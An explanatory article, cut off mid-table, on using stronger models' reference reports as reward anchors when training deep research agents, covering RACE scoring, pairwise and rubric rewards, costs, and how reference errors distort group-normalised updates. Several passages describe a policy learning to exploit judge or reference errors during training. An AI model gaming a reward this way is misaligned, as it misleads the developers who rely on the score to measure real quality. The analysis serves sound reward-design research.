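# Reference reports written by strong models as reward anchors

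## What is a model-written reward anchor, and why use one?

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes a report, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward anchor is a reference report on the same task that serves as the baseline for the reward. A model-written anchor is produced by a stronger AI system rather than a human expert. It costs a dollar or two and takes minutes to produce, but its faults affect the reward.

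### One question, one training step

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, contains a question about Horn & Hardart, an American restaurant chain that sold food from vending machines. The user wants a cultural history that explains how the company's sponsorship of early radio shaped its brand, why writers, songwriters and film-makers kept returning to its dining rooms, and how its rise and decline fit wider changes in city eating. Suppose a developer adds this question to a training set.

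The model being trained is called the policy. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) writes it as π(r | q, E), the probability of each possible report r given the question q and the evidence E available for it. Training should make better reports more probable. Because the policy samples its output, it can search and write differently each time it attempts the Horn & Hardart question. Each complete attempt, from the first search to the last sentence, is called a rollout. Eight rollouts per question is realistic; *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used that many to train research agents.

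Before training began, a stronger system wrote its own report on Horn & Hardart, called the reference report. A separate language model, the judge, now receives the question, the reference and one rollout, and scores the rollout relative to the reference. It scores the other seven rollouts the same way. The reference works as an anchor because the judge compares all eight rollouts with the same report.

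The score can be crude or graded. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on general long-form writing rather than web research, gave 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. RACE, the scoring method in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives a graded score, where 50 means the judge rates the two reports equally.

Then comes the update. Group-normalised training, of which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best-known form, rewards each rollout relative to the other rollouts on the same question. If the rewards are R₁ to R₈, the standard calculation gives rollout i an advantage of

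Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

For example, an invented group of four reports, kept small to simplify the arithmetic, might have scores of 40, 44, 46 and 50. The mean is 45 and the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, −0.3, +0.3 and +1.4. The update makes the searches and sentences of the last report more likely and those of the first less likely. The policy receives only these numbers, without the reference or an explanation of why one report did better.

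Developers can run this loop without an anchor. *O-Researcher* (2026), for example, trained a research agent with GRPO, and its judge scored each report against the question alone, on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The argument for adding a reference is that scores of this kind have problems and that nothing firmer is available to score against.

### No answer key

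When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, a program can check it and supply the reward for training. For the Horn & Hardart question, a program could check a date or the name of a radio programme, but it could not settle what the automat came to stand for in American films, or how much weight that deserves beside the company's finances. Du and colleagues say it is "almost impossible" to establish a definitive standard answer to complex research questions. *Self-Evolving Deep Research* argues that long reports rarely allow one reliable verifier or one fixed score, because a report can be factually supported but have poor coverage or mishandle contradictory evidence.

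*DRBench Pro* builds a partial answer key for each question from the links between Wikipedia pages. The key is a list of facts and relations that a judge looks for in the report. On the Horn & Hardart question, an agent running GLM 5.2 wrote 2,214 words and covered 29% of the list, while one running DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 1,372 words and covered 46%. The longer report deserved its lower score because it had less substance. But the list checks only whether the facts are present, not how good the argument is. It also hides differences between good reports. On a question about the temperance movement, o3 Deep Research and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39% and 42%, but they covered such different parts of the subject that neither report could serve as the key for marking the other.

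### Why scoring each report alone is weak

Without an answer key, a developer can ask a judge how good a report is. Du and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that judges tended to give uniformly high scores, which masked real differences in quality. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, measured the same weakness on 331 sets of two to four reports, where the reports in each set answered the same question at similar length. Judges picked the better of two reports far more often when they saw the reports together than when they scored each one separately. The gap averaged 24.8 percentage points for pairs and 28.4 points for sets of four. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, got 80% of the pairs right when it compared the reports and 50.6% when it scored them separately. The separate scores bunched at a few round values, most often 80 and 85, so reports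 of clearly different quality tied or came out in the wrong order.

Ties of this kind are especially harmful in group-normalised training. If the judge gives all eight Horn & Hardart reports an 85, every score equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the eight rollouts. A reference gives the judge something specific to compare each report with, which makes it more likely to distinguish between them. The judge could also compare the rollouts with one another, but comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons, while comparing each report with a shared reference takes eight.

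The figures from Liu and colleagues probably overstate the benefit of comparison somewhat, because many of their "correct" rankings come from RACE, which compares reports with a reference. Their judges also compared candidate reports with each other rather than with a fixed anchor. Du and colleagues tested the reference more directly by removing it from RACE and leaving the rest in place. Agreement with human experts on which of two reports was better fell from 71.33% to 66.56%, a difference of about 14 of the 300 pairs, which covered 50 Chinese-language tasks. When the judge was asked only for an overall score, with neither a reference nor detailed criteria, it agreed with the experts 58.89% of the time, so the criteria and their weights account for more of the improvement than the reference does.

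Both results come from benchmarks. The closest evidence from training is again from general writing. Lei and colleagues report that a model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 83.71 to 86.98 after training against references, compared with 84.50 after training on separate scores.

A developer who has a strong system's reports could also train the policy to imitate them, and many do so as a first stage. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a research agent trained in stages, justifies further training by noting that imitation depends on what the teacher did and leaves no room for improvement by trial and error with real tools. With an anchor, the policy can search and write in ways the stronger system never tried, and earn a high reward if the judge prefers the result.

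### What a reference costs

*DRBench Pro* lists the model-call cost of each report it collected in the summer of 2026. The best comparison for expert work is *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks that records how long each task takes and what the work is worth. Tasks in its gold subset take 9.49 hours on average, with a median of 5 hours. The last column below shows each unit cost multiplied by 1,000, for a training set of 1,000 questions.

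| Source of the reference | One reference | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Deep Research | $0.21 | $207 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | $1.30 | $1,297 |
| Claude Opus 5 with search | $1.81 | $1,811 |
| o3 Deep Research | $2.13 | $2,130 |
| Human professional, median task | $174.81 | $174,810 |
| Human professional, average task | $398.46 | $398,460 |

The comparison is rough, because *GDPval* covers many kinds of professional work and a cultural history of a restaurant chain might take more or less time than its average task. But the median human task costs about 80 times as much as the most expensive model report in the table, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

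Figures from whole projects support the same conclusion. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which built a benchmark for research reports with text and images, used about 420 person-hours at roughly $20 an hour, for a total of about $8,400. About 180 of those hours went to labelling evidence and to reviewing and refining "silver" reports, which are references that fall short of a gold standard. Lei and colleagues spent $608.71 on API fees and about 76 hours of GPU time to generate and grade candidate references from several models for their whole dataset. They can reuse these references in every later training run, which costs about $53.50 in judge fees per run.

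Paying experts to score the rollouts themselves would be worse still. According to Du and colleagues, even a reader with a PhD needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly. An update on 32 questions with eight rollouts each produces 256 reports, or 128 to 256 hours of expert reading, and a training run has hundreds of updates. Liu and colleagues reasonably call exclusive reliance on experts at that scale "prohibitively expensive". In *DRBench Pro*, a judge model cost $0.27 per report. At that rate, judging eight rollouts costs about as much as one reference from o3 Deep Research, but the developer pays for the judging each time the question is reused and for the reference only once.

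Paying more for an expert-written reference does not guarantee that it is accurate. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on their own fields, and told them that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. This weakens the assumption that a reference is accurate because an expert wrote it, though it does not give an error rate for expert-written references, since checking someone else's claims is a different task from writing a report.

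### Measuring a finished system and training a new one

Du and colleagues built RACE for evaluation. Their references came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, as available in April 2025, and they used them to rank other companies' finished systems. A developer who puts the same kind of reference into a training loop is using it for a different purpose, even if the judge, prompt and formula stay the same. A project can both evaluate and train, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* did. It evaluated its agents with the DeepResearch Bench protocol and Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge, but took its training rewards from another judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which used criteria specific to each question.

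Suppose the reference on Horn & Hardart repeats a wrong date from a much-copied web page, and the judge marks down reports that give the right one. On a benchmark, a careful system loses a fraction of a point and may rank one place too low. Its behaviour does not change, and whoever finds the mistake can correct the reference and rerun the ranking. In training, rollouts that relied on that page receive more reward than those that used an archive, so the update favours relying on such pages, and the habit can carry over to unrelated questions. The policy learns to exploit the error without intending to deceive or ever seeing the reference. Correcting the date afterwards does not undo the change to the policy.

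Averaging also protects a benchmark from scoring errors more than it protects a training run. Across four research agents, average RACE scores had a 99.54% correlation with average expert scores. On individual pairs of reports, the same method agreed with the experts only 71.33% of the time. (The experts agreed with one another 68.44% of the time, so part of the shortfall reflects real difficulty.) Even a bare request for an overall score reached a correlation of 98.89% on the averages. A correlation over only four systems can easily be high, but the contrast matters because a leaderboard depends only on the averages, whereas group-normalised training uses the score of each report. Random errors in those scores partly cancel over thousands of rollouts, but errors in a consistent direction do not, and the policy moves towards them for as long as training lasts.

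A model-written reference can bias the reward, because the reward may favour reports that share the reference's factual mistakes, omissions and habits of length and style. The judge may also give higher scores to text from its own model family, so the choice of judge and reference can shift the reward for reasons unrelated to quality. Once the policy writes about as well as the reference, comparing its reports with the reference may no longer distinguish a good report from a better one.

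## How does a judge turn a reference report into a reward?

A judge can turn a reference report into a reward in two ways. It can decide whether the policy's report is better than the reference, which gives a comparison reward, or check whether the policy's report contains what the reference contains, which gives a matching reward. If the policy reproduced the reference word for word, the copy would score in the middle of the scale under a comparison reward, because it ties with the reference, but would get the maximum score under a matching reward.

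Relative scoring (the method in RACE) and pairwise comparison both produce comparison rewards, while rubrics drawn from a reference produce a matching reward. To see how the methods differ, suppose the policy writes two reports on Horn & Hardart. Report A covers mostly the same material as the reference, but in less detail. Report B uses company records that the reference lacks, discusses different films and gives a different, well-supported explanation of the chain's decline.

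### Relative scoring: RACE step by step

RACE starts from the question alone. The judge reads it and decides how much each of four dimensions should count: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results. If w_d⁽ʲ⁾ is the weight for dimension d on trial j, the final weight over T trials is

W_d = (1/T) Σⱼ w_d⁽ʲ⁾.

The prompt from Du and colleagues includes examples of how to adjust the weights to suit the task. For a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, the weights are 0.35 for insight, 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability.

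Next, the judge breaks each dimension into criteria for this question, with weights that add up to 1 within the dimension. For Horn & Hardart, the comprehensiveness criteria might be coverage of the radio sponsorship (0.5), the automat's place in books, songs and films (0.3) and the company's rise and decline (0.2). The judge writes these criteria before it sees any report, so the reference doesn't influence them.

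A separate step then removes links, citation marks, footnotes and source lists from both reports, because Du and colleagues found that long or complicated citation formats could disturb the scoring. This makes sense for their benchmark because a second procedure, FACT, fetches each cited page and checks whether it supports the sentence that cites it. But a developer who uses only the RACE score as the reward does not directly reward accurate citation.

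The judge receives the question, the criteria, the policy's report and the reference report. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and scores each report from 0 to 10, where 4 to 6 is average and 8 to 10 is excellent. The prompt labels the reports "article 1" and "article 2" without identifying the reference, so the judge has no instruction to treat the reference as correct and can score the policy's report higher on any criterion.

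The rest is arithmetic. Suppose the judge gives Report A 8, 6 and 6 on the three comprehensiveness criteria. Its score for the dimension is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 7. With invented scores for the other dimensions, the totals might look like this:

| Dimension | Weight | Report A | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Insight | 0.40 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
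| Readability | 0.10 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 8.0 |

RACE divides the policy's total by the sum of the two totals:

final score = S_tgt / (S_tgt + S_ref).

Report A gets 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.467, which the leaderboard would show as 46.7. If the judge gives Report B a total of 8, the same as the reference, it gets 8 / (8 + 8) = 0.5. Even a perfect 10 would score only 0.556 against this reference, which is why RACE scores are so close together. Du and colleagues advise readers to compare rankings and proportional differences rather than absolute values.

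The division has little effect on training. As long as the reference's total stays fixed, dividing cannot change the order of the rollouts, and it barely changes their advantages. For example, if four rollouts have totals of 6, 7, 8 and 9, group normalisation of the totals gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the developer first divides each total by the sum of that total and a reference total of 8, the advantages become −1.40, −0.39, +0.50 and +1.28. The reference affects the update mainly because the judge reads it while scoring, which changes the totals.

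The judge scores the reference again each time it scores a rollout, and may give it a different total each time. A rollout that gets 7.2 when the reference gets 8.5 earns less (0.459) than one that gets 7 when the reference gets 8 (0.467). Some of this variation may be useful, since a strong rollout can expose a weakness in the reference that the judge would otherwise miss, but the rest is noise that the formula passes into the reward.

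### How well RACE agrees with experts

Du and colleagues checked RACE on reports that four agents wrote for the benchmark's 50 Chinese-language tasks. They recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise. For each task, three annotators scored all four reports, and no annotator handled more than three tasks. The work took 225 hours. In each pair of reports on a task, the one with the higher average overall score from the three annotators counted as the experts' preference.

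The researchers then changed one part of RACE at a time. The table shows the share of pairs on which each version agreed with the experts, and how closely its ranking of the four reports on each task matched theirs (1 is a perfect match). The ranking column covers the 37 tasks on which the experts agreed reasonably well with one another.

| Scoring method | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation within a task |
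|---|---|---|
| RACE in full | 71.33% | 0.59 |
| All weights removed | 71.11% | 0.58 |
| Positions of the two reports reversed | 69.56% | 0.55 |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.33% | 0.58 |
| No reference | 66.56% | 0.51 |
| Plain request for a score | 58.89% | 0.44 |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% | – |

Among the changes that keep most of RACE in place, removing the reference hurts results the most in both columns. The second column matters more for training, because group-normalised training depends on ranking reports that answer the same question. The elaborate weights contribute almost nothing, so a developer who wants a reward that takes less compute could probably drop them first.

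These differences were measured on 300 pairs. A figure of 71% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points if the pairs were independent, but they are not fully independent because six come from each task. The drop of 4.8 points without the reference is therefore suggestive rather than precise, and the drop of 1.8 points with the positions reversed could be partly chance.

RACE's figure is higher than the experts' own 68.44%, but that doesn't mean the judge evaluates reports better than an expert does. RACE was compared with the average of three annotators, which is more stable than any one annotator's opinion. The human figure probably compares individual annotators with each other, in which case the experts had a harder target to match.

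A reference therefore helps a judge tell finished reports apart. The study doesn't show whether the score is safe to optimise, because as far as it reports, none of the four agents had trained against RACE. Training could make reports that exploit the judge's mistakes common among the rollouts, even if they were rare among the study's 200 reports. The study also compared separate products, whose average RACE scores on the full benchmark ranged from 40 to 49. Rollouts come from one policy and may differ only slightly, so the judge probably agrees with experts less often when comparing them. In addition, the study used Google's Gemini models for both the judge and the references.

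Du and colleagues later published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, the published version reports the same agreement figures as the June 2025 preprint, but some system scores differ. Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research rises from 48.88 to 49.71, OpenAI Deep Research falls from 46.98 to 46.45, and Perplexity Deep Research falls from 42.25 to 40.46. A score just below 50 is expected for Gemini, since the references came from the same system. Because scores changed between versions of the benchmark, a gap of a point or two between scores from different versions is weak evidence of which system is better.

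### Pairwise comparison

The judge can also skip the detailed scores and just decide whether a report is better than the reference. Under the rule from Lei and colleagues, a win earns 1, a tie earns 0.5, and a loss earns 0. If the judge's decisions match the totals in the example, Report A loses and Report B ties.

Under this rule, the reward doesn't depend on how far apart the reports are. A report with a total of 5 would earn 0, just as Report A does, although RACE would give it 0.385 and Report A 0.467. Reports with totals of 7.9 and 8.1 would get almost the same RACE score, but one would earn 0 and the other 1 if the judge can detect the difference. Pairwise comparison therefore distinguishes sharply between reports close to the reference in quality, where the judge is also most likely to make a mistake, and not at all between reports that all fall well short of it.

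After group normalisation, a tie can count for or against a report. Suppose five of eight rollouts lose, one ties and two win. The average reward is 0.31, so the losing reports get advantages of −0.73, the tie gets +0.44 and the wins get +1.60. The update reinforces the tied report even though it did not beat the reference. If most of the group had won, the tied report would have had a negative advantage.

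The order in which the judge reads the two texts also matters, because language-model judges tend to favour the one they see first. A common remedy is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped. Lei and colleagues instead always put the policy's text second, which halved the number of judge calls. This also made wins harder to earn, and they wanted that extra pressure on the policy. The handicap is the same for every rollout, but with only three possible rewards it does not simply cancel out in the group average, and some reports that are slightly better than the reference will earn a tie or a loss.

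Lei and colleagues report an agreement of 0.75 between their judge and human judges. This is not comparable with RACE's 71.33%, because the texts and pairs were different. They also tested the trained models on 100 sampled writing instructions, and annotators chose their texts more often than those from the strongest models trained only by imitation. The main runs used PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, but a version with GRPO reached almost the same average score across three writing benchmarks (84.51 against 84.49). The annotators' choices are evidence that optimising a pairwise reward can improve text for human readers, but they come from general writing, where the model does not search the web or have to represent its sources correctly.

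In deep research, pairwise comparison is more familiar as an evaluation method than as a reward. DeepConsult, a benchmark of business and consulting questions, scores a system by comparing its reports with those from OpenAI Deep Research. A developer could use the same comparison as a reward by applying it to rollouts instead of finished systems.

### Rubrics drawn from the reference

For a matching reward, a model first reads the question and the reference and turns the reference's content into a rubric. The judge then checks each rollout against the rubric and does not need to see the reference again. If w_k is the weight of item k, and m_k is 1 when the report satisfies the item and 0 when it does not, a simple version of the reward is

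reward = Σₖ w_k m_k / Σₖ w_k.

For Horn & Hardart, the rubric might give 4 points for explaining how the radio sponsorship shaped the brand, 3 for discussing the two films that the reference treats as central, 2 for attributing the decline to competition from fast-food chains, and 1 for stating how many restaurants the company had at its peak. Report A satisfies every item except the one on fast food and earns 8/10 = 0.8. Report B explains the radio sponsorship, but it discusses other films, gives another explanation for the decline, and omits the number of restaurants, so it earns 4/10 = 0.4.

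The ranking of the two reports has reversed:

| | RACE | Pairwise comparison | Rubric from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reward | Comparison | Comparison | Matching |
| Report A | 0.467 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Report B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best possible score | 0.556 | 1 | 1 |

Report B loses under the matching reward because its better evidence and different films were not in the reference. It loses by more when the rubric items follow the reference's answers closely. B's explanation would get credit under an item that asked the report to "explain why the chain declined", but not under one that specifies fast-food competition. However, more general items bring the rubric closer to a checklist that someone could have written from the question alone, so the developer gains less from having a reference.

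A system that uses a rubric can produce either a comparison reward or a matching reward. RACE uses a comparison reward because its judge scores both the new report and the reference on a list of weighted criteria drawn from the question. A matching reward needs criteria drawn from the reference's content.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that another model wrote with a reference answer in view. Those answers are much shorter than research reports, and a key fact or conclusion is easier to put into a rubric than a whole cultural history. The closest equivalent for research reports is a benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du et al., 2026), which has 9,430 yes-or-no items for 132 research tasks, about 71 per task, derived from expert-written investigative articles. The items cover recall of information, analysis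 and presentation. A language model helped extract them, and people spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, about three hours per task. Extracting a rubric from a model-written reference without this review would take far less work, but nobody would have checked whether each item was correct or important.

Li and colleagues found that even the strongest systems they tested satisfied fewer than half of the items, and they interpret this as a large gap between current systems and human experts. Such a gap probably explains part of the result, but a system also gets a low matching score when it gives a good answer that differs from the expert's, as Report B does. We can't tell from the percentage alone how much each contributes.

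### MindDR: RACE as a training reward

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has used RACE's criteria to train part of a research agent called MindDR. *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how separate agents plan the work, search the web and write the report. The writing agent has its own stage of reinforcement learning, in which it receives a question, an outline and search results that the developers collected earlier, and writes a report without searching further. This training can therefore improve how the agent organises and explains its evidence, but not how it looks for evidence.

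Each training example includes a reference report and a set of RACE criteria that a strong language model wrote with the template from DeepResearch Bench. Some examples leave out the search results to save money and avoid irrelevant material. For these, a strong model read the criteria before writing the reference, so it could address each point the judge would later score. Unlike RACE's original references, these references have an advantage over the policy, because the standard prompt for writing a report does not contain the criteria.

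MindDR's judge sees a reference report alongside the generated one, so the main part of MindDR's reward is a comparison reward. According to the technical report's appendix, the scoring model evaluates "two articles (the generated report and a reference report)", and its prompt calls for a comparison and two scores from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The main text describes the reward as a score against the criteria and does not mention a second report in the judge's prompt.

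Yang and colleagues do not state whether they then divide by the sum of the two totals, as RACE does, or use only the policy's total. The choice would hardly affect the ranking of rollouts on quality alone, but MindDR adds two other terms:

R = R_RACE + λ_c R_cite + λ_f R_format.

R_format subtracts 1 for each of three kinds of formatting error, and the λ values set how much the extra terms count. Suppose λ_f is 0.1. If R_RACE is the ratio, an improvement from 7 to 10 against a reference at 8 adds 0.089, which is less than the 0.1 subtracted for one kind of formatting error. If R_RACE is the total on the 0 to 10 scale, the same improvement adds 3, and the 0.1 hardly matters. The developers tuned the λ values to the error rates they saw in training but do not report the values, so it is unknown how much formatting counts relative to writing quality.

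R_cite compares the number of citations in a report with the number in the reference. A report gets +0.1 if its total citations and its valid citations both reach 70% of the reference's number, −0.1 if only the total does, and −1 if the total falls short. A citation counts as valid when its description is sufficiently similar to the passage it cites. If the reference has 40 citations, the threshold is 28. A report with 60 citations, 20 of them valid, then gets −0.1, while a report with 25 citations, all valid, gets ten times that penalty because its total is below 28.

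Training on this reward raised the RACE score of the version built on Qwen3-32B from 43.32 to 48.82 on MindDR Bench, a set of 500 questions from users of Li Auto's assistant. Adding the training examples without search results raised it to 50.60. Some other measures got worse, including the rate of table errors, which rose from 0.41% to 2.70% in the run that scored 48.82 before a later training stage reduced it. The training algorithm also made a large difference to the agent's search ability. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the Chinese-language web, accuracy stayed at about 36% with an algorithm called DAPO but fell to 28.6% with GRPO, although both runs used the same kind of reward.

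Yang and colleagues report that the finished system scores 52.5 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above parity with that benchmark's reference reports. Their breakdown by training stage gives 51.77, which is also the system's score on MindDR Bench, so one of the tables may carry the wrong label. Both the evaluation and the reward use RACE, so the scores show that the policy learned to do well under RACE on new questions, but they are weak evidence that readers would find the reports better. RACE does not measure citation accuracy, which was 80.25% on MindDR Bench, down from 82.14% for the previous version of the system.

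MindDR also doesn't measure how much the reference contributes. Yang and colleagues compared training algorithms and mixtures of training examples, but they report no run in which the judge saw only the criteria. Their gains could come mostly from the criteria, or the reference could matter more in training than it did in the benchmark study.

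## How do mistakes in the reference enter the reward?

A reference report can contain false statements or outdated facts, cite sources that don't support its claims, or leave out important material. How much harm each fault does depends on the type of reward. A matching reward passes on the reference's mistakes almost automatically, while a comparison reward passes them on only when they change the judge's opinion of the policy's report.

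### Four faults and two rewards

False statements and unsupported citations often occur together, but either can occur alone. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes two cases. In one, a report falsely claimed that Britain's competition regulator closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, and cited a government page that gives the closing date as 3 November. In the other, a report correctly put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a web address that had never existed. *DeepFact* points out that a cited page may itself be out of date or disputed. A claim can therefore be false even when its citation supports it.

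Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. The Horn & Hardart reference, for example, lacked the company records that Report B used. Facts can also go out of date after the stronger system writes the reference. Du and colleagues' original references date from April 2025, so an agent that attempts the same tasks in October 2026 can find eighteen months of newer material.

| Fault in the reference | Matching reward | Comparison reward |
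|---|---|---|
| False statement | Reports that repeat it earn credit, and reports that give the truth do not | The effect depends on whether the judge accepts it as true |
| Unsupported citation | No effect if the claim is true and the rubric tests only the claim | No direct effect under RACE, which removes citations before scoring |
| Omission | The missing material earns nothing | The missing material can earn credit if the judge sees its value |
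| Outdated fact | Reports with the newer fact lose the item | The judge may mark down the newer fact, especially if its own training data are old |

Unsupported citations look harmless in this table, but neither reward gives the policy credit for checking its sources. Unsupported citations in the reference can also distort a reward that counts citations, such as MindDR's. If 8 of the reference's 40 citations are unsupported, MindDR's 70% threshold is still 28, but counting only the 32 sound citations would lower it to 23. A report with 25 valid citations would get the heaviest penalty because of the reference's bad ones.

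### Twenty claims, four of them false

Suppose the Horn & Hardart reference makes 20 claims, of which 4 are false, and the developer turns each claim into a rubric item of equal weight. A report that makes all 16 true claims and none of the false ones scores 16/20 = 0.80. Each error a report shares with the reference adds 0.05, so only a report with all four errors can score 1.

The next table shows an invented group of four reports. All of them make the 16 true claims, but they share different numbers of errors with the reference.

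| True claims | Shared errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.41 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.90 | +1.41 |

The update makes the only fully correct report less likely and the least accurate one more likely. The rewards differ by at most 0.10, but group normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so small differences produce large advantages when the reports differ in no other way. In a real group, the reports would also differ in how many true claims they cover, so the errors would account for less of the difference in reward. The errors could still reverse a ranking. For example, a report with 15 true claims and 2 shared errors earns 0.85, more than the fully correct report.

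The policy never sees the reference, so it can share an error only by arriving at it independently. This limits the damage. Write the reward of rollout i as qᵢ + eᵢ, where qᵢ is what it would earn from a faultless reference and eᵢ is the change that the faults cause. The numerator of its advantage is then

(qᵢ − mean of q) + (eᵢ − mean of e).

If no rollout repeats any of the four errors, every rollout loses the same 0.20, so the second bracket is zero and the advantages don't change. The errors lower the highest score an honest report can get, but they don't affect what the policy learns. An error affects learning only if some rollouts repeat it and others avoid it. A wrong date on a widely copied web page is such an error. A figure that the reference-writing system made up is much less likely to be one, unless other models tend to make up the same figure.

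Omissions affect the reward through the same equation. Suppose the reference lacks five important facts about Horn & Hardart. A rollout that includes all five earns nothing for them, and it loses 0.10 if it drops two of the listed claims to make room. A rollout that corrects an outdated figure in the reference also loses credit for that item, so it scores no higher than if it had left the figure out.

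### When the judge compares the two reports

Under a comparison reward, the effect of a false claim in the reference depends on whether the judge recognises it as false. If it does, the judge gives the reference a lower score, which raises every rollout's reward by a similar amount and so hardly affects the update. A rollout with the same error rightly loses marks too.

If the judge accepts the four false claims as true, they count towards the reference's comprehensiveness, and a rollout that repeats them looks more complete than one that does not. The judge may also use the reference to check the policy's report. Suppose a rollout deserves 7.5 against a reference at 8, but the judge takes off half a point because the rollout gives the correct date for the first radio programme and the reference gives a wrong one. The rollout's RACE score falls from 0.484 to 0.467. Under the pairwise rule,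 the same deduction would change the reward from 1 to 0 for a rollout that drops from 8.2 to 7.7, but would not change it for one that drops from 7.5 to 7.0, which was already below the reference.

RACE's judge gets both dates in the same prompt but has little basis for choosing between them. It does not look anything up, and the cleaning step has removed the citations that might have shown which date came from an archive and which from a travel blog. The judge has to rely on what it learned in training and on how convincing each report sounds.

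Omissions from the reference do less harm under RACE than under a reward for matching the reference. RACE's criteria come from the question, so a report can earn credit for material the reference lacks, as long as the judge can tell that the material is important and not invented.

### How common the faults are

Du and colleagues measured a citation accuracy of 81.44% for Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, the system that wrote their references. Its reports averaged 111 supported citations each, which at that accuracy implies about 25 unsupported ones. FACT, their citation check, counts duplicate statements once and uses a smaller Gemini model as its judge.

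Du and colleagues measured this figure on the reports that the system submitted to the benchmark, but they selected the references from articles it had written by April 2025, so the figure is not an error rate for the references. Also, a claim may be true even if its citation doesn't support it, as in the Synopsys example, and FACT does not check statements without citations. The figure does show that a high RACE score does not reliably indicate careful citation. Perplexity Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 90.24%, although its RACE score was well below Gemini's.

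*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the facts in 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems. An agent extracted statements about numbers, dates, events and people, whether or not the report cited a source for them, then searched the web and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. Manus was the most accurate system, with 82.3% of its statements labelled right and the other 17.7% labelled wrong or unknown. But it came second to last on report quality, with 5.95 out of 10. Gemini led on quality with 8.51 and was also one of the two most accurate systems. Even so, a developer who chose references by quality score alone would have passed over Manus.

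In *DeepFact*, 27.0% of the test claims were unsupported, excluding errors the researchers had planted. A sentence counted as unsupported if the wider literature contradicted any part of it or was inconclusive about any part. The researchers chose claims that were important and likely to be wrong, so the rate for a whole report should be lower. However, a model turning a reference into a rubric would probably also pick the important claims.

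In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated invented claims from misplaced citations by comparing each claim with everything the agent had retrieved. For Gemini's agent, 11.0% of claims had no support in any retrieved document, and another 11.0% were supported by a retrieved document other than the one cited. OpenAI's agent invented more claims (14.6%) and misplaced fewer citations (7.5%). The researchers chose their 100 questions to provoke errors, so these rates probably overstate the problem on ordinary tasks.

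Four false claims in 20 is therefore a pessimistic assumption for a strong system. The measurements between 18% and 27% all count unverifiable claims along with false ones, so one or two false claims in 20 would fit them better. By the same arithmetic, a fully correct report would then earn 0.95 or 0.90.

Omissions may be more common than false statements. On the same set of difficult questions, Gemini's agent took no effective step towards 18.8% of the separate requirements in the users' questions, compared with 4.2% for OpenAI's. These measurements do not count outdated facts separately. How often outdated facts appear in a training set would depend mostly on the subject and on how long the developer keeps the references. A history of a defunct restaurant chain would go out of date slowly, while a review of investment in AI computing in 2025 with an outlook for 2026, one of the tasks from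 Wang and colleagues, would do so within months.

### Judges with a wrong reference in front of them

The experiments that vary reference quality use questions with short, checkable answers, and none trains a policy. They show how a judge behaves when the reference is wrong, but they can't give an error rate for research reports.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) started with references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Of the 40 references for mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 and concluded that its corners lay on a straight line, when the area is 3. The benchmark's users had been grading other models against these answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current systems make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

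The researchers corrected the 40 references and added 160 questions on business and finance, with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 responses. The analysts reached no usable consensus on 13% of the responses, even though questions of fact leave less room for argument than essays do. The researchers dropped those responses. Five of the models then acted as judges, with different kinds of reference in the prompt. The table gives their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

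| Reference in the judge's prompt | Agreement with the analysts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
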